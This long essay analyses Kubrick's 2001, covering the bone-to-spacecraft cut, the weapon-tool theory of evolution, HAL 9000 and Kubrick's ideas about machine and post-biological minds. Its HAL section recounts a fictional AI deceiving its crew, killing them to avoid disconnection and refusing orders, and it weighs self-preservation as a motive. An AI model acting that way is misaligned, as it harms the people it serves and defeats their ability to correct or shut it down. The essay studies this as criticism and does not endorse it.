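# Tools, Technology and Evolution in Stanley Kubrick's 2001: A Space Odyssey

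## What happens in 2001, and what does the cut from bone to spacecraft say about tools?

*2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science-fiction film that the American director Stanley Kubrick made in England for the studio Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer and released in April 1968. Kubrick wrote the screenplay with the British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, whose novel of the same name came out a few months after the film.

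The film begins in prehistoric Africa, where a starving band of man-apes finds a black slab, the monolith, and soon learns to kill with a bone. The action then jumps to about 2001. An American official, Heywood Floyd, flies to the Moon to inspect a second monolith, which sends a radio signal towards Jupiter. Eighteen months later the spaceship Discovery is heading there under the control of a talking computer, HAL 9000. HAL kills four of the five crew before the survivor, David Bowman, shuts it down. At Jupiter Bowman meets a third monolith, falls through a tunnel of coloured light and grows old in an elegant bedroom. The slab appears again at the foot of his bed, and he becomes the Star Child, a foetus-like being floating above Earth.

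The evidence about what this means comes from the film, Kubrick's interviews, Clarke's novel and the critics, and these sources often disagree. Kubrick was willing to explain the plot. He told Joseph Gelmis, in *The Film Director as Superstar*, that alien explorers left the first slab on Earth four million years ago to influence the evolution of the man-apes. They buried the second on the Moon as "a kind of cosmic burglar alarm", and left the third in orbit around Jupiter until humans got that far. When Gelmis asked about the film's meaning, Kubrick declined to explain it because the answer would "differ from viewer to viewer", but he was unusually direct about the bone and the spacecraft.

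### The opening sequence

"The Dawn of Man" lasts about twenty minutes and has no dialogue. It opens on dry, empty country with bones lying about. The man-apes pick at thin scrub while tapirs feed beside them, and the two species mostly ignore each other. A leopard drops onto one of the man-apes. Then a rival band arrives at the water hole and drives the group off amid screaming and arm-waving, but none of them are injured. At night the displaced group huddles under a rock ledge, awake and listening.

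In the morning the monolith is standing among the apes. They panic, then creep back and touch it, but it does nothing visible. A shot looking up from its base shows the sun just clearing the top edge, with a crescent moon above.

The decision not to show the monolith teaching the man-apes came late. In Kubrick and Clarke's draft screenplay of *2001*, a copy of which appeared online in 2024, the object is a transparent cube that drums, hypnotises the man-apes and shows them moving pictures. They watch a well-fed family lounging outside a cave, then a male killing a warthog with a stone, first at full speed and then slowly enough to copy. Kubrick told Gelmis that something so explicit risked looking like "an advanced television teaching machine". The finished film shows the slab and then the discovery of tools, and viewers infer that one caused the other.

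The discovery comes as a man-ape, called Moonwatcher in the script and novel but unnamed in the film, squats over an animal's skeleton. After a brief shot of the monolith, he picks up a long bone and taps with it idly, then harder, then smashes the skull in slow motion to the fanfare from Richard Strauss's *Also sprach Zarathustra*. Between the blows, Kubrick inserts shots of a tapir crashing to the ground. The editing links the bone to killing while Moonwatcher is still only hitting a skeleton.

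Next the band eats raw meat. It then returns to the water hole, this time with some members carrying bones. The rival leader charges, Moonwatcher clubs him down, and others come forward to hit the body. The rest of the rivals retreat. Moonwatcher flings his bone into the air, and the camera follows it as it turns. As the bone falls, Kubrick cuts to a long, pale spacecraft above the Earth.

The ape-men use the bone to hunt before they use it to fight, though only minutes of film separate the two. The draft screenplay marks the jump forward with a title card announcing Part II and the year 2001, but the finished film has no such card. No new title appears until the voyage to Jupiter, so Floyd's trip to the Moon technically falls under "The Dawn of Man". This arrangement fits very well with what Kubrick told the *New York Times*, though he may simply have wanted a clean cut.

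### Kubrick's account of the weapon-tool

On 14 April 1968, twelve days after the premiere, that paper published *In 2001, Will Love Be a Seven-letter Word?*, William Kloman's interview with Kubrick. Kloman asked what connected the bone to the spacecraft. Kubrick replied that the link was very close and the time between them very short. The difference, he said, was "not enormous, on an emotional level".

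He backed this with a theory of human origins. "Man's whole brain has developed from the use of the weapon-tool," he said, calling this the watershed of natural selection. He also thought it "simply an observable fact" that all technology grew out of the same discovery. To describe people's emotional attachment to weapons, he cited Bernard Shaw's line that man's heart is in his weapons, without mentioning that the Devil says it in *Man and Superman*. Kubrick then extended this love of weapons to machines in general, giving the smell of a Nikon camera and the feel of an Italian sports car as examples.

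Kloman then suggested that people in the film were becoming more like computers. Kubrick disagreed, saying that people were not getting more objective or rational and still acted on "the same primitive instincts we started out with four million years ago". By this account, tools improve while their users stay the same. Kubrick applied the point to nuclear weapons. He thought countries had behaved very responsibly since the bomb, but that careful planning would not prevent catastrophe for ever. He called technical remedies "first aid" for a problem that was moral and spiritual, and perhaps evolutionary.

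There is some tension in this argument. If using the weapon-tool built the human brain, then the technology changed its users a great deal. Kubrick can still maintain that humans have not changed only by separating intelligence, which grew enormously, from instinct, which stayed the same. He never says this explicitly, but it is the most charitable reading, and it matches the scenes after the cut, where Floyd's colleagues can build a base on the Moon but also lie to the Russians about what they have found there.

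It also makes the monolith's role awkward. A theory in which tools built the brain does not require aliens, because natural selection explains the whole change. In the film, the aliens provide the one step that the man-apes seem unable to take alone, and the theory applies only after that.

### Whether the spacecraft is a bomb

If the first craft on screen is a weapon, the cut joins one weapon to another and Kubrick's argument becomes almost literal. The production record clearly shows that he and Clarke conceived it as one. The historian Robert Poole, in *The Myth of Progress* (2018), quotes an early screenplay from Kubrick's archive in which the first spacecraft we see are American and Russian bombs of a thousand megatons each. A narrator was to explain that hundreds of such bombs circled the planet and could burn its entire surface. In the copy of the draft that circulates online, the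 narrator adds that twenty-seven nations now have nuclear weapons. He compares the long peace to an airline's perfect safety record, which nobody expects to last.

People who worked on the film went on calling the objects bombs. Frederick Ordway, its scientific adviser, complained in a memo to Kubrick after the release that the film now cut to "the orbiting bombs" without warning. He ended by pleading for the missing narration to be put back and objecting to "gaping empty spaces where gaping empty spaces don't belong". Jerome Agel printed the memo in his 1970 anthology, *The Making of Kubrick's 2001*, and the SF Encyclopedia's entry on *2001* relies on that book to identify the craft as a nuclear weapons platform.

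The film doesn't tell the audience any of this. The only clues are small national markings on the satellites, including those of the United States Air Force. No one in the film mentions them, and nothing detonates. When Kubrick discussed the cut with Kloman, both men said "spacecraft".

The simplest reason is that Kubrick cut the narration. Gelmis describes it going bit by bit, whereas the SF Encyclopedia describes a frantic purge in the last three weeks before the press screening. According to NASA, Kubrick cut much of it without telling Clarke. Without narration, only the markings could identify the bombs, and Kubrick seems to have been content with that. Clarke later recalled that Kubrick wanted nothing more to do with bombs after *Dr. Strangelove*, his 1964 comedy about nuclear war. The critic Alexander Walker, who wrote a book about Kubrick with his help, reported that Kubrick had come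 to think the bombs had "no place at all in the film's thematic development". The idea was also out of date, since the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons from orbit.

So the craft was designed as a bomb, but the finished film shows only an unexplained satellite. Critics who call the cut "weapon to weapon" are right about the plan, but they got it from the script, the novel or the crew. Kubrick's thesis still holds after the change and is arguably stronger, because the cut now links the club to technology in general, as he did when he spoke to Kloman, and not just to later weapons.

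### The case for rupture

Matthew Gumpert (2026), in *Jump Cut*, thinks most critics have misread the cut by taking it as a picture of progress, or at least of development. He quotes Walker, for whom evolutionary progress "proceeds through technological development", and the scholar David Hoch, who writes of a "transition" from prehistoric to modern man. Gumpert replies that the film contains no transition, only a bone and then a spaceship with no gradations between them, and that a viewer who wants a story has to add one.

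Gumpert's evidence is mostly formal. The bone is falling while the ship moves sideways, so the two shots do not quite match, and he thinks this is deliberate. He sees similar abrupt changes elsewhere in the film: choral music stops suddenly when the scene changes, the monolith appears without warning, and older Bowmans replace younger ones without any ageing in between. He draws on the Soviet director Sergei Eisenstein, who held that editing creates meaning through the collision of two shots. On this view, the cut makes us notice how different the bone and the ship are, rather than equating them.

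Much of this is right about the film as it stands. Kubrick deliberately left out human history. Clarke had written a chapter for the novel to cover the gap, taking the man-apes through language, farming and cities. Poole found in the archive that Kubrick thought the chapter pedantic and undramatic, and fatal to "the beautiful transition from man-ape to 2001". Gumpert can cite the omission as support, but Kubrick's wording is a problem for him because "transition" is the term he objects to. Kubrick also spoke to Gelmis of the man-apes' "evolutionary progression", as Gumpert concedes in a note, and told Kloman that the link was very close.

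Gumpert sets up a choice between progress and rupture, but Kubrick took neither position. He claimed continuity without progress, with the same creature having the same feelings about a much better object. His remarks don't settle what the film means, as he said himself, but the SF Encyclopedia also reads the cut this way, as a sign that humanity is still at a primitive stage despite its complex tools. This reading depends on the collision Gumpert describes, because the likeness between bone and spacecraft would be trivial without the shock of their difference. It also depends on the likeness, which Gumpert plays down even though Kubrick, who could have cut to anything, chose another long, pale object hanging in the air.

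### Where the idea came from

The theory that Kubrick described to Kloman as observable fact was still fairly new and contested in 1968. It originated with Raymond Dart, an anatomist in Johannesburg who in 1925 had described *Australopithecus*, a small-brained, upright relative of humans. Dart later studied thousands of broken animal bones from the South African cave of Makapansgat. Some parts of the skeleton were much more common than others, and he concluded that *Australopithecus* had selected them as clubs, daggers and scrapers. He also thought paired dents in fossil baboon skulls matched the knobbed end of an antelope's leg bone. If he was right, our ancestors used weapons long before they had large brains.

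The American writer Robert Ardrey popularised Dart's claims in his 1961 bestseller, *African Genesis*. He wrote that the weapon "had fathered the man", and not the other way round, as people had always assumed. Poole notes that Louis Leakey and other professionals were rejecting Dart's claims at the time.

Ardrey's influence on the film is well documented. Clarke's *2001* diary, published in *The Lost Worlds of 2001*, records that he finished *African Genesis* on 2 October 1964. A phrase about intelligence as "a gift from the stars" caught his eye. Ardrey meant mutations caused by cosmic rays, but Clarke saw that the phrase suited a plot about aliens. On 20 November he visited Harry Shapiro, head of anthropology at the natural history museum in New York, who "took a poor view of Ardrey". Clarke and Kubrick therefore had reason to know, more than three years before the premiere, that an expert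 thought little of their source.

That same day Kubrick wanted the aliens to turn man into a carnivore, and Clarke replied that man always had been one. A day later Kubrick proposed aliens who teach "commando tactics" to our pacifist ancestors, which Clarke enjoyed but thought unworkable. Kubrick kept the underlying idea. In the draft screenplay, Moonwatcher beats a rival's head against the ground before the cube arrives. Kubrick objected to this kind of violence when he reviewed the novel in the spring of 1966. The man-apes might be territorial, he wrote, but killing had not "entered significantly into their lives". He wanted violence and the tool to arrive together. In May 1967, as he prepared to film the sequence, he drafted a new narration that, according to Poole, copied large chunks of *African Genesis*. It included the claim that man had emerged from the apes "for one reason only: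 because he was a killer".

Kubrick cut this narration along with the rest but kept the story it was written for, which differs from Ardrey's account in one respect. Ardrey's ancestors are killers by nature, while Kubrick's are timid, hungry vegetarians who become killers within a day or so of meeting the monolith.

Sherwood Washburn, an American anthropologist, set out a milder theory in "Tools and Human Evolution", an article in *Scientific American* in September 1960. He argued that upright apes with small brains began using simple tools, and that the better users left more offspring. Selection then favoured skilled hands and larger brains, which produced better tools, and the cycle repeated. Large canine teeth lost their purpose once hands could do their work. Washburn counted weapons among the tools, and he later wrote on the importance of hunting, but his argument works equally well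 for digging sticks and cutting stones. In 1957 he had also questioned in print whether *Australopithecus* was the hunter at Makapansgat or the prey. Kubrick's sentence about the brain is close to Washburn's theory, but his insistence that the tool was a weapon is Ardrey's.

### What later finds did to it

The fossil case for Dart's armed ape collapsed. C. K. Brain, a South African palaeontologist, spent years studying how bones collect in caves and published the results in 1981 as *The Hunters or the Hunted?* In Namibia he examined goat bones that villagers had thrown away and their dogs had chewed. The surviving parts were much the same as those in Dart's collection, because dense bone withstands chewing better than soft bone, whatever animal does it. The bones Dart took for weapons were largely the leftovers of carnivores. At another cave, Swartkrans, Brain found that two holes in the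 skull of a young man-ape matched the spacing of a leopard's lower canines. The fossil evidence therefore supports the leopard in Kubrick's opening better than it supports the bone club.

Later finds support Dart and Washburn's view that tools came before large brains. In 2015 Sonia Harmand and colleagues reported stone tools about 3.3 million years old from Lomekwi in Kenya. Some archaeologists doubt that the tools belong to the layer that gave the date, but undisputed stone tools from Ethiopia are about 2.6 million years old, and human ancestors had brains much smaller than ours for a long time after that. Tools may well have helped to produce large brains, along with diet, social life and perhaps cooking.

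These early tools are flakes and hammering stones, good for cutting meat off a carcass, breaking bones for marrow and pounding plants. Bone tools come later in the record. In 2025 Ignacio de la Torre and colleagues described 27 of them from Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania, made about 1.5 million years ago by striking flakes from the limb bones of large animals, chiefly elephants and hippopotamuses. They are far older than anyone had expected regularly made bone tools to be, but well over a million years younger than the first stone tools. Their shaped edges suggest heavy work such as butchery. Some simpler bone tools from Swartkrans have wear that best matches digging in termite mounds. The oldest surviving wooden spears, from Clacton in England and Schöningen in Germany, are only a few hundred thousand years old.

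This evidence has an obvious gap. Moonwatcher's club is an unworked bone, which would probably look like any other bone after being swung once or twice, and a wooden club would have rotted. We therefore can't rule out that one man-ape clubbed another at a water hole. Chimpanzees, which make simple tools, also kill members of neighbouring groups, usually with hands and teeth. But Kubrick made the much larger claim that clubbing built the brain and founded all technology, and there is no good evidence for that. The hypothesis that tools shaped human evolution is respectable and has a long record of stone tools behind it, but the idea that weapons did so rested largely on Dart's bones, most of which were probably left by hyenas and leopards.

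Brain's work has no bearing on his remark about emotional distance, which concerns how people feel about the things they make. The remark would be just as true or false if the first tool had been a stick for gathering termites.

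## Why does HAL turn on the people it serves?

HAL 9000 is the most capable tool in the film and the only one that kills without anyone wielding it. The film gives no explicit reason for the killings. Kubrick, Clarke and the critics have offered several explanations, which are best judged against the order of events aboard Discovery.

### The false alarm

Kubrick and Clarke introduce HAL through a BBC television interview with the crew. HAL runs the ship and keeps three hibernating scientists alive. It tells the interviewer that no 9000 computer "has ever made a mistake or distorted information", and he thinks he hears pride in its voice. He asks Bowman whether HAL has feelings. Bowman says HAL acts as if it does, because that makes it easier to talk to, but he doesn't think anyone can truthfully say whether the feelings are real.

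HAL then beats the other waking astronaut, Frank Poole, at chess, though it misnames one of the winning moves. Kubrick was a strong player and may have planted the error as an early sign of trouble, or it may be a mistake in the script.

Later HAL admires Bowman's sketches and asks whether he is having second thoughts about the mission. It mentions the rumours of something dug up on the Moon, the tight security, and the decision to bring the scientists aboard already asleep after months of separate training. Bowman guesses that HAL is working on its psychology report on the crew, and HAL agrees. The audience learns only at the end that HAL already knew the purpose of the mission. HAL is therefore distorting information when it confesses to a "suspicion" that something is odd, although it told the BBC that computers of its kind never do so.

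HAL apologises for the questions, then breaks off to report a fault. The alarm begins three seconds after the apology, according to the timings in Wobisch's *All HAL 9000 Phrases from the Movie* (2017). HAL predicts that the AE-35 unit, which keeps the ship's antenna pointing at Earth, will fail completely within 72 hours. Bowman goes outside and replaces it, but finds nothing wrong with the old one. HAL suggests putting it back and letting it fail. Mission Control then reports that results from an identical 9000 computer on Earth, using the same data, indicate that HAL is wrong. HAL attributes the disagreement to human error.

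### The killings and the disconnection

Poole and Bowman shut themselves in a pod, one of the small craft used for work outside the ship. HAL can't hear them there, but it reads their lips through the window. The two men decide to put the unit back. If it doesn't fail, they will have to disconnect HAL's higher functions and leave the automatic systems running. Bowman says that no 9000 computer has ever been disconnected and that he isn't sure what HAL would think about it.

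When Poole goes out to refit the unit, HAL drives Poole's own pod at him, severing his air hose and sending him spinning into space. Bowman takes another pod to fetch him but leaves his helmet behind. While he is away, HAL switches off the life support of the three hibernating crew members, and when he returns it refuses to open the doors. It tells him that the mission is "too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it" and that it knows about the plan to disconnect it. Bowman lets go of Poole's body, opens the emergency airlock with the pod's mechanical arms, blows off the pod's hatch and shoots through the vacuum into the airlock without a helmet. He then pulls the lever that closes the door.

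He then floats into the small red room that houses HAL's mind and loosens its memory blocks one at a time with a little key. HAL advises him to take a stress pill, admits to some poor decisions and promises to do better. It says it is afraid and can feel its mind going. As more blocks come out, it recites a speech from its earliest days, giving its date and place of origin. It then sings "Daisy Bell", a song its instructor taught it, and its voice slows until it stops. Bowman hardly speaks, just as HAL said nothing while it killed the sleepers. According to The Independent's *Story of the Scene*, Kubrick held the camera himself for most of the shot.

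A screen then shows Bowman, the only surviving crew member, a message that Heywood Floyd recorded before departure. It was meant to play once the ship reached Jupiter and the whole crew was awake. In the message, Floyd reveals the discovery on the Moon and says that, for security reasons, only HAL has known about it during the voyage.

### What Kubrick and Clarke said

Shortly after the film opened, Kohler interviewed Kubrick for the magazine *EYE* and asked why HAL should rebel. Kubrick said he didn't like to get into interpretation. He was more forthcoming with Gelmis. He said that HAL went through "an acute emotional crisis" when it couldn't face the signs that it was fallible, and he compared the crisis to a nervous breakdown.

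Clarke attributed HAL's behavior to the secret it was ordered to keep. In his novel, merely concealing the truth gives HAL a sense of wrongness that in a human being would be called guilt. The strain of hiding the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole makes HAL err, and like a neurotic it can't see its own symptoms. It kills when they threaten to disconnect it. Clarke's sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), gives the same explanation. HAL's designer, Dr Chandra, finds that officials had ordered a machine built for accurate reporting to keep a secret. The sequel also adds a motive for the murders, because with the crew dead HAL would no longer have to lie.

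Kubrick once accepted much of this. The draft screenplay survives online as The Script Savant's *2001 A Space Odyssey*, and its pages on HAL date from December 1965. In it, after the disconnection, an expert called Simonson explains on screen from Earth what went wrong. Two months earlier, Poole had asked HAL whether the mission was only a routine continuation of the space programme, and HAL had said yes, as ordered. Simonson thinks that this order conflicted with the rest of HAL's programming, which made it tell the truth, and that HAL developed "neurotic symptoms". They centred on the link with Earth because HAL may have blamed the people there. The final trigger was the prospect of disconnection, which must have seemed like death to a machine that had never been unconscious. "We have ordered him to disobey his conscience," Simonson says, though he calls the theory very speculative.

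Kubrick also tried using a second computer to explain HAL's behaviour. Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick* prints part of a draft in which another HAL interrupts the disconnection to tell Bowman that he is doing the right thing. Kubrick cut both devices, along with the narration, and Clarke was not entirely happy about it. The critic Don Daniels quotes him as saying that he personally would have liked a rationale for what HAL does.

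A change between the draft and the film makes Kubrick's later explanation more plausible. In the draft, Mission Control tells Bowman not to worry too much, because other computers of HAL's generation have made obsessional errors of this type. In the film, the whole series has a perfect record, so a single mistake is a much greater shock to the crew, and presumably to HAL.

### Which explanation fits the order of events

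Self-preservation is the obvious motive, and HAL all but states it when it refuses to open the doors. The philosopher Daniel Dennett makes the case for this motive in *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett and Stork, 2020), a 1990s essay reissued with an introduction by David Stork. If he had to defend HAL in court, Dennett would argue that Bowman's decision to disable it was a form of assault. It wasn't murder, because Bowman removed the memory blocks intact and someone could put them back. But HAL may not have known that, and if it expected to be destroyed, it had a very strong reason to attack first.

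The threat of disconnection explains HAL's attacks on Poole and Bowman. It explains the killing of the sleeping crew less well, since they threatened nobody, though they might have sided with Bowman once awake. It can't explain the false alarm, because nobody mentions disconnection until the conversation in the pod, more than twelve minutes of screen time after HAL reports the fault.

The two spacewalks count heavily against the theory that HAL's alarm was a lie. HAL knows that the ship is on its way to meet aliens, and some viewers conclude that it invented the fault to cut Discovery off from Earth and get the astronauts outside, so that it could meet the aliens without them. This would explain HAL's actions, but HAL had much the same opportunity to kill on both spacewalks. On the first, Bowman was outside while Poole stayed in the ship, and HAL let Bowman finish the job and come back in.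 HAL killed Poole on the second, when the two men had changed places. The most important event between the spacewalks was that HAL saw them planning to disconnect it.

HAL's proposal to put the unit back also looks sincere. It sent Poole outside again, but it was also the surest way to show that HAL was wrong. Bowman makes this point in the pod, and Poole answers that this would be true only if HAL knew it was wrong. Poole is probably right, and HAL seems to believe its own report.

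Kubrick's explanation, that HAL has a crisis over its own fallibility, accounts for the middle of the story better than self-preservation does. It explains why HAL insists on human error, and it gives HAL a second reason to kill Poole, who dies on his way to carry out the test that would have shown whether HAL was wrong. But it also can't explain HAL's first mistake, because the crisis can't begin until HAL has made one.

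HAL's first mistake may not need a special cause. Kubrick told Kohler that HAL's name came from "heuristic" and "algorithmic", two methods of programming. Heuristic methods save time by taking shortcuts that usually work, so Dennett thinks a heuristic computer incapable of error is close to a contradiction. He quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who said in 1946 that a machine we expect to be infallible can't also be intelligent. On this view, HAL made an ordinary mistake, and everything else followed from its refusal to admit it.

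HAL's twin on Earth is an identical machine with the same data, so it should have made the same mistake. Since it didn't, either a hardware fault or HAL's experience on the voyage must have set the two apart. The only relevant experience the film tells us about is that HAL has been deceiving the people it talks to every day about the mission's real purpose.

Clarke's account is therefore the best of the four. It gives separate causes for the error and the killings, and both are present at the right time. The film supports it by placing HAL's most evasive conversation immediately before the alarm, and Simonson's theory may explain why HAL chose the antenna. The extra motive in *2010* is weaker, because HAL didn't need to kill anyone to stop lying. Floyd's recording would have revealed the secret when the ship reached Jupiter.

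Kubrick's explanation is compatible with this if it describes a later stage. The secret produces the error, HAL can't accept the error, and the astronauts' response to both makes HAL dangerous. But this reading relies partly on the novel and on pages that Kubrick discarded. Someone who has only seen the film learns about the secret after HAL has stopped singing, and then has to work out how it might have affected HAL.

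### Tool, child or rival

HAL is the first tool in the film with aims of its own, unlike Moonwatcher's bone, which does nothing until he picks it up. The crew have given HAL control of their air, the ship's doors and the life support of their hibernating colleagues. As Poole says in the pod, it controls every aspect of ship operations. Daniels sees the conflict that follows as a repeat of the killing at the water hole, except that the tool now does the killing.

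HAL also needs tools. Because it has no body, it uses a pod to murder Poole. Bowman uses the mechanical hands of another pod to get back into the ship. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who advised Kubrick, recalled sketching those hands for him. Once inside, Bowman defeats HAL with a lever, a key and his own hands. This is the most basic use of tools since the opening sequence, and he is again fighting for his life.

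Whether HAL is still a tool at this point affects who is to blame. Poole and Bowman discuss it as a piece of equipment that may have to be shut down. If that is all it is, responsibility lies with the people who gave it contradictory orders, as Simonson says in the draft. Stork makes a similar point about real machines in his introduction to Dennett's essay, where he expects that for quite some time yet the guilty mind will belong to some human using AI. But HAL seems to be more than faulty equipment, since it reads lips and begs for its life, and Bowman was already wondering what it would think.

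Kubrick's remark to Kloman that man's machines "are his children" suggests seeing HAL as a child rather than a tool. The remark is only slight evidence, because Kubrick was talking about machines in general and went straight on to cameras and sports cars. Clarke develops the idea further in the novel, where HAL learns English during a few weeks of "electronic childhood" and is created innocent, like its makers. The film supports the comparison in the disconnection scene, when HAL goes back through its education to its first song. The draft is more explicit and has HAL protest that it will become childish, and then nothing. A parent who had told a child never to lie and then made it keep a terrible secret would share the blame for what happened, so HAL's makers would share the blame whether HAL is seen as a child or a tool.

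Daniels treats HAL more like a rival. He finds four forms of consciousness in the film: the man-ape, the human, the computer and the transformed Bowman. Each reveals the limits of the one before. He isn't sure that HAL belongs in the series, though, since it may be only one human faculty greatly amplified. His doubt has some merit. HAL is quicker and better informed than the astronauts, but it fails because of fear, and probably pride, which are human weaknesses too.

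HAL doesn't set out to replace anyone either. Even while Bowman is taking it apart, it says it wants to help him. It becomes a rival when Poole and Bowman decide they can't trust it with the mission and it decides the same about them at almost the same moment. Given what each side knows, neither is being unreasonable.

### What Kubrick expected of thinking machines

Kubrick wanted HAL to be credible to specialists. On 22 September 1965 he wrote to Roger Caras, the vice-president of his production company, that he was "badly in need of a mad computer expert" to advise on dialogue and jargon. In the memo, reproduced in BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks 'mad computer expert'*, he said he wanted someone with an eye on the future and asked whether IBM could lend him one. The following August he asked whether IBM knew that a main theme of the story was "a psychotic computer". In a reply quoted in *What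 was HAL?* (Abrams, 2017), Caras said he had made it very clear to IBM that HAL causes deaths, and that the company had no objection as long as the film didn't connect its name with the failure.

Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research and a professor at MIT, had much less information. He told Web of Stories that Kubrick wouldn't reveal the plot, so he knew little about HAL except that it would be an intelligent machine. In another recording from 2011, Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, he remembered Kubrick asking whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky expected very good voices but doubted that the machines would understand much of what they said. Kubrick used only the prediction about voices. According to Science & Film's *Marvin Minsky and HAL 9000*, Minsky also advised that such a computer would consist of many black boxes, but the many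 boxes on the set are transparent.

This makes Kubrick's remark to Kohler that computer experts generally agreed about the ultra-intelligent machine sound a little too confident, at least about the date. His claims about emotion also vary in strength. In April 1968 he told Kloman that emotions "may be" part of the equipment of computers more intelligent than people, perhaps as a short cut to forming attitudes. He later told Gelmis that most advanced theorists thought it inevitable that a very intelligent machine able to learn from experience would develop equivalents of fear, love, hate and envy.

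The weaker claim is easier to defend. A machine that has to act quickly in a complicated world needs a way to decide what matters, and Dennett suggests that HAL might have internal states that redirect its attention and reorder its priorities, much as emotions do in people. Such states could go wrong in similar ways. This doesn't mean every intelligent machine must have them. Dennett's own counterexample is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played Garry Kasparov in 1996 and didn't need them.

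It also doesn't follow that HAL feels anything. Kubrick had a firm opinion during production, and a February 1966 draft that Abrams found in Kubrick's archive describes HAL as "a conscious being, capable of pain and pleasure". In the film, however, Bowman tells a BBC interviewer that he is unsure whether HAL has feelings. People still find the scene relevant. The blog post *Hal had feelings in 2001* (disassociated, 2026) recalls the interview in response to a report that the in-house philosopher at the AI company Anthropic considers it unsettled whether AI can feel anything.

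Kubrick thought that machines like HAL would soon share the planet with us, and he wanted the film to make people imagine what that would be like. He told Gelmis that a learning machine could become as incomprehensible as a human being. In Alexander Walker's *Stanley Kubrick Directs* he went further, saying that once a computer learns from experience and has more information than any number of human geniuses, the first thing to happen is that you no longer understand it. Poole and Bowman have this problem with HAL. They can test the antenna unit, but they can only compare HAL with its twin and talk about their bad feelings, and they never learn why the two machines disagree.

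Kubrick also asked Walker's readers to consider why machine intelligence should be any less sacrosanct than biological intelligence, and suspected that the answer might not flatter us. In Northern Public Radio's *When Robots Attack, Who's Responsible?*, the philosopher David Gunkel similarly asks whether Bowman has the moral right to disconnect HAL. Bowman has a good defence, since HAL has killed four people and just tried to kill him. But if Kubrick's 1966 note is right, Bowman is also doing something terrible to a conscious being, and Kubrick makes us listen for several minutes as HAL asks him to stop.

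## What did Kubrick think intelligence becomes once it leaves biology?

Kubrick thought that living creatures might defeat death and then replace themselves with machinery, ending up in much the same condition as HAL, who never had a biological body. He thought they might eventually do without machinery too. He explained these ideas in interviews in 1968, but very little of them is visible in the film.

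### From ageing to pure energy

Kubrick gave his shortest answer when Kloman asked what form advanced life elsewhere might take. He began with the end of ageing, which he thought likely "even for man within a couple of hundred years". Once science has achieved that, he said, you become part animal and part machine, then all machine, and "eventually, perhaps, pure energy".

Only some of this is Kubrick's own opinion. The guess about immortality is his, but he introduced the machine stages with "it's generally thought", just after saying that nobody particularly expected biological life to last very long. He presented the last stage as his own view, qualified with "perhaps", and added that we can't imagine what a million-year jump in science would produce.

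"Generally thought" was an exaggeration, though the physicist J. D. Bernal had imagined something similar in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), in which people move their brains into mechanical bodies and may end up as light. Clarke admired that book, and by 1968 Kubrick had been working with Clarke for four years. The novel of *2001* contains the same sequence, including the phrase "machine-entities", so it is hard to say how much of it was Kubrick's own idea.

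He repeated the idea in Playboy (1968), this time without crediting anyone else. He said that species much older than ours "may have progressed" from biology, a fragile shell for the mind, into "immortal machine entities". Over a far longer period, they could then "emerge from the chrysalis of matter" as beings of energy and spirit. He was a little firmer with Gelmis, telling him that truly advanced beings would "probably" have shed their biological form.

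He was much less cautious about calling the change good. When Kloman said that pure spirit sounded very Platonic, Kubrick agreed. He said that people had reached towards this state in all their mythology, out of an instinctive awareness of "the advantages and perfection of the non-biological condition".

Kubrick's attraction to the idea may have been personal. Flashbak's *Stanley Kubrick On Life, Death And God's Ferret Of Fear* reprints another part of the Playboy interview, in which he blames his refusal to fly on an acute awareness of mortality. He says the knowledge of death gnaws at everyone like a "tiny ferret of fear". In *The Lost Worlds of 2001*, Clarke reproduces a March 1965 diary entry about his fight to stop Kubrick from bringing the astronaut Poole back from the dead, which Clarke blamed on Kubrick's "obsession with immortality".

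Kubrick said nothing about whether the machine at the end of this process would still be the same individual. Calling the body a shell assumes that the mind can leave it. That is easier to accept if the body is replaced gradually than if someone builds a copy and the original dies. "Pure energy" is also unclear, because energy is a property of physical systems, not a material that a mind could be made of. A mind needs some stable structure to hold its memories. In the novel, Clarke gives his aliens frozen lattices of light for this purpose, but he says little about how they would work.

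### A scientific definition of God

Kubrick told Playboy that "the God concept is at the heart of 2001", although he did not believe in any of Earth's monotheistic religions. He thought one could construct "an intriguing scientific definition of God", and did so with an argument about probability.

Kubrick began with about 100 billion stars in our galaxy and about 100 billion galaxies in the visible universe, or about 10²² stars altogether. These estimates have held up reasonably well. He then guessed that a great many stars have a planet in a stable orbit, neither too hot nor too cold. In 1968, nobody had confirmed a planet around any other star. Astronomers have since found more than 6,000, so he was at least right that planets are common.

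His next two claims are still guesses. He said it was "fairly certain" that life would emerge on such a planet within a few billion years, and that the odds of some of it becoming intelligent were high. Earth is the only known example of either, and a biased one, because anyone who asks how common they are must live on a planet where both happened.

The number of stars can't make up for this. If one star in a billion billion produces an intelligent species, the visible universe contains about ten thousand of them, or one for every ten million galaxies. If the odds are a million times lower, we are very probably alone. Kubrick's figures don't rule out either possibility.

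Kubrick's view about age had better support. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old in a universe of 13.8 billion, and the astronomer Charles Lineweaver estimated in 2001 that Earth-like planets are on average 1.8 billion years older than Earth. If intelligence is common, much of it has had far longer to develop than ours. Whether civilisations last long enough to benefit is also a guess.

Kubrick reasoned that because humans had gone from almost nothing to spacecraft in a few thousand years, minds with a head start of millions or billions of years would be as far above us as we are above ants. He suggested that they might communicate by telepathy, ignore the speed of light and have complete mastery over matter. This is pure speculation, and some of it contradicts known physics, but his conclusion requires only that such beings would be "incomprehensible to us except as gods".

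The definition therefore describes how these beings would look to less advanced ones. It covers knowledge and power, which Kubrick called the twin attributes of all deities, but leaves out goodness. It also leaves out creation, since these gods evolved inside a universe that already existed. A Christian or a Muslim would probably say that he had omitted the most important part. Kubrick claimed only that creatures who were once at our level could have acquired the attributes that people traditionally assign to God.

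He also declined to say that any such creature existed. When Playboy asked whether he really thought that man might be their plaything, he replied, "I don't really believe anything about them; how can I?" He was much more confident, at times too confident, that intelligent life of some kind exists elsewhere. He told Kloman that the newly discovered radio sources called pulsars pointed to "highly advanced civilizations", though when Kloman asked whether the evidence was conclusive, he argued from probability instead. Within about a year astronomers had worked out that pulsars were spinning neutron stars.

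### Bowman in the zoo

No alien appears in the film, and nothing on screen explains the bedroom where Bowman grows old or his rebirth as the Star Child.

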